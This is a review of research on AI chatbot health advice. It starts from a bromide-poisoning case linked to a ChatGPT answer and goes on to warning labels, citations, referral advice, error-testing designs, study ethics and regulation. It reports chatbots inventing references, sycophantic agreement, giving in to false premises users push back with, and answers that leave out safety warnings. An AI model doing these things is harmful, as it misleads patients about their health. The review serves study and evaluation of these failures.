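*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He soon began hallucinating and tried to escape. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. For three months he had replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide he bought online. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

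The man told his doctors that he had read about the harms of table salt and decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. He consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide can replace chloride. According to the report, this substitution was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning.

His doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody can say whether ChatGPT recommended eating bromide, named it in reply to a question about chemistry, or gave a warning that he ignored. The doctors inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its answer included bromide. The answer also included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. It is therefore plausible, but not proven, that the man received a similar answer.

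Press accounts are less careful. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states that the chatbot suggested the swap and that the doctors' test was about removing chloride from the diet, but according to the case report, the doctors' question didn't mention food.

If the man asked only the chemistry question, the answer was true and matched his wording. A lay rater who saw only the text could have given it the top score for meeting his intent. But it included no warning and no question about what he planned to do with the bromide.

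Later chatbots seem to handle the question better. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) informally tested four chatbots on it, and none repeated the mistake. He found that the remaining problem was missing information in the answers.

### What warnings do to trust and to decisions

The most common safeguard is a line such as "AI can make mistakes" below the chat. This warning can lower people's trust without changing what they do, so a study needs to measure both. The table shows the results of two large experiments. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), which wasn't about health, tested banners above a chat with an AI that tended to agree with its users. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested detailed explanations of risk with 500 American adults.

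| Warning | Effect on trust | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Banner disclosing that the system is an AI, compared with no banner | None detected | Little |
| Banner warning that the AI is sycophantic, compared with no banner | Lower by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations | Little |
| Cards explaining specific risks, compared with "AI can make mistakes" | Lower by 0.45 standard deviations (from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5) | Not measured |

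The banner experiment had 2,610 participants, so it could have detected quite small effects. The explicit warnings changed what people thought of the AI, but had limited effect on how susceptible they were to its advice. The result may not apply to health advice, because a person who doubts that advice can call a doctor.

Moving the disclaimer or making it bold may not help much either. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short texts on finance, medicine and AI, with the disclaimer in various places or missing. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, and its position made no significant difference. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for a bold one, so the question can't have measured the disclaimer's influence properly. A few participants were more confident in the text because they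 took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty.

Zhou and colleagues showed participants warning cards that were much more detailed than a one-line disclaimer. Each card named a risk, showed an example health conversation and explained what was wrong with the reply. Participants had to wait five seconds and rate the card's importance. Some cards were about language models in general and others about their use for health, and some participants also read how these models produce text. Everyone then viewed the same five conversations, with unedited answers from GPT-5.2.

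Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones did. Explaining how the models work had a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. People who read the cards leaned more towards web search for medical questions and for help with living with a condition, but they still preferred a chatbot for company.

The researchers also hoped the cards would make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without them, which isn't a significant difference. But people who understood AI well were more confident with the cards. Among those who understood it less, trust fell more, without a corresponding change in confidence.

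Lower trust is only an improvement if people become warier of wrong answers than of correct ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 answers are wrong, and people act on 60% of the wrong answers and 80% of the correct ones. A warning that lowers both figures by 10 percentage points would stop one person from following wrong advice and nine from following correct advice. Zhou and colleagues didn't vary whether the answers were correct, so their experiment can't show whether the cards made people more discerning.

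### Citations, follow-up questions and referrals

Unlike warnings, citations can help users check a particular claim, but only if the sources exist. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* (August 2026) found that 18.2% to 50.0% of ChatGPT's references and 10.0% to 58.3% of DeepSeek's were invented, depending on the questions. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which is less misleading than inventing them.

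A citation can also make people less careful. Physicians were much less likely to resist a language model's wrong advice when it included a citation, and patients, who know less medicine, might do even worse. According to Zhou and colleagues, explanations had a similar effect in earlier experiments, making people rely on the AI more without helping them tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones. Wording that conveys uncertainty can reduce overreliance, though the effect varies with the task and the user.

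Unlike warnings, follow-up questions address a cause of bad answers. Failure to take a patient's history was the most common fault in the primary care audit. Chatbots that ask for context have received higher ratings and, in the Fitbit study, suggested the right diagnosis more often, but neither result shows that users made better decisions.

A chatbot could also check a question for false premises before it answers. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports, however, that weak checking makes a model's answers to ordinary questions worse.

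Referral advice is the remedy most closely tied to a patient's decision, but the evidence mainly covers how often chatbots give it, not how often people follow it. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* offers a useful way to measure whether the advice varies with urgency. Two people sorted 227 real patient questions into three levels of urgency. The researchers then rated 908 answers from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 on a five-step scale from "no disclaimer" to advice to get urgent help. A chatbot that tells everyone to see a doctor would get the same score at every level of urgency, and its advice wouldn't help someone decide whether to go tonight.

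An experiment could give people the same answer with no referral, with "consult a healthcare professional", or with a specific instruction such as "call the dental surgery on Tuesday morning". Researchers would then compare what each group decided to do, both for urgent problems and for minor ones.

### Testing for each kind of error

Measuring how often a chatbot makes a certain kind of error requires experts to check its unedited answers. To test whether the error misleads readers, researchers can compare how readers respond to answers that are identical except for one planted error.

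| Kind of error | Checking the chatbot | Testing readers |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Clinicians compare each claim with a guideline | Change one fact, such as a dose, and ask what they would do |
| Omitted warning | List the essential warnings before reading the answers | Delete one warning and ask when they would seek help |
| False premise | Use real questions that contain a mistaken assumption | Remove the correction and ask whether they still believe the assumption |
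| Unjustified confidence | Compare the wording with the strength of the evidence | Give right and wrong advice in both certain and tentative wording |
| False reassurance or alarm | Use similar cases that differ in urgency | Change the stated urgency and ask where they would go, and how soon |
| Commercial sources | Open every link and record who runs the page and what they sell | Swap a public source for a seller's page and compare trust |

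Answers to questions with false premises need two scores, one for correcting the assumption and one for going along with it, because an answer can do both, as GPT-5's did with the splinter. For *MedRedFlag*, physicians wrote a specific check for each question, such as "Does the response describe splinter removal?" An automated grader then applied these checks and agreed with physicians on 93% of the labels compared. The grading instructions in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* sensibly give the grader the false claim and, where available, an explanation of why it is false, and tell it to ignore style and helpfulness.

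Some users introduce a false premise only when they object to the first answer. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) contains templates for testing this, in which the tester asks a medical question and then disputes the answer with a false claim. The claim is unsupported in one version, backed by an invented study in another, and backed by invented experts and guidelines in a third. For example, after a chatbot has correctly told the woman on apixaban to keep taking her tablets, the tester could reply that everyone stops blood thinners three days before a tooth extraction, and see whether the chatbot changes its advice.

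The same planted errors can test whether a warning helps. Each participant sees a right or a wrong answer, with or without the warning, which makes four groups. If the warning lowers the share who would follow wrong advice from 60% to 50%, the study needs about 385 people in each of the two wrong-answer groups to detect the drop with 80% power. To show that the warning deters people from following wrong advice more than sound advice, the study needs about 640 people in each of the four groups, assuming the share who would follow sound advice stays at 80%.

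### Showing people wrong advice

Planting errors in chatbot answers means deliberately giving people bad medical advice, which some may remember later. The risk is greatest for patients, who are also the most informative raters. A patient who takes apixaban, unlike a healthy student, could act on a false timetable for stopping it. Researchers can reduce the risk by showing the most dangerous errors only to people without the condition. With patients, they can use milder errors and have a clinician correct the errors before the session ends.

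Consent involves a trade-off between protecting participants and observing how they normally behave. Mingole and colleagues warned participants beforehand that the answers could be misleading or harmful. Such a warning may make people more watchful than they would be at home, so a study of planted errors would overestimate how many they notice. Zhou and colleagues instead introduced their experiment as a study of general attitudes and explained its purpose at the end. Researchers need an ethics committee's approval before withholding the purpose, and they should still tell participants from the start not to act on anything they read.

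The debrief by Zhou and colleagues included all the risk information, a warning not to rely on the example conversations, and places to find verified information and professional support. Researchers who plant an error need to correct it more specifically. They should show the participant the false sentence, say that they put it there, explain why it is wrong and give the correct advice. If they left out a warning, they should show the participant that warning.

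Participants can click through a debrief without reading it, so the last screen should include a question about the correct advice and repeat the correction for anyone who gets it wrong. Participants who leave early also need the correction. Contacting some participants a week later would show whether they remember the correction or only the error.

### What regulators require

In the United States and the European Union, how health software is regulated depends largely on its intended purpose. Software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating individuals can count as a medical device, which must meet safety and performance requirements. A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside those rules, even when people ask it about their health.

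Other laws concern what users are told. The EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Neither provision limits how many answers may be wrong. In the banner experiment, disclosing that the system was an AI had no detectable effect on trust. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the medical journal *eClinicalMedicine*, calls for further regulation, research and guidance for the public.
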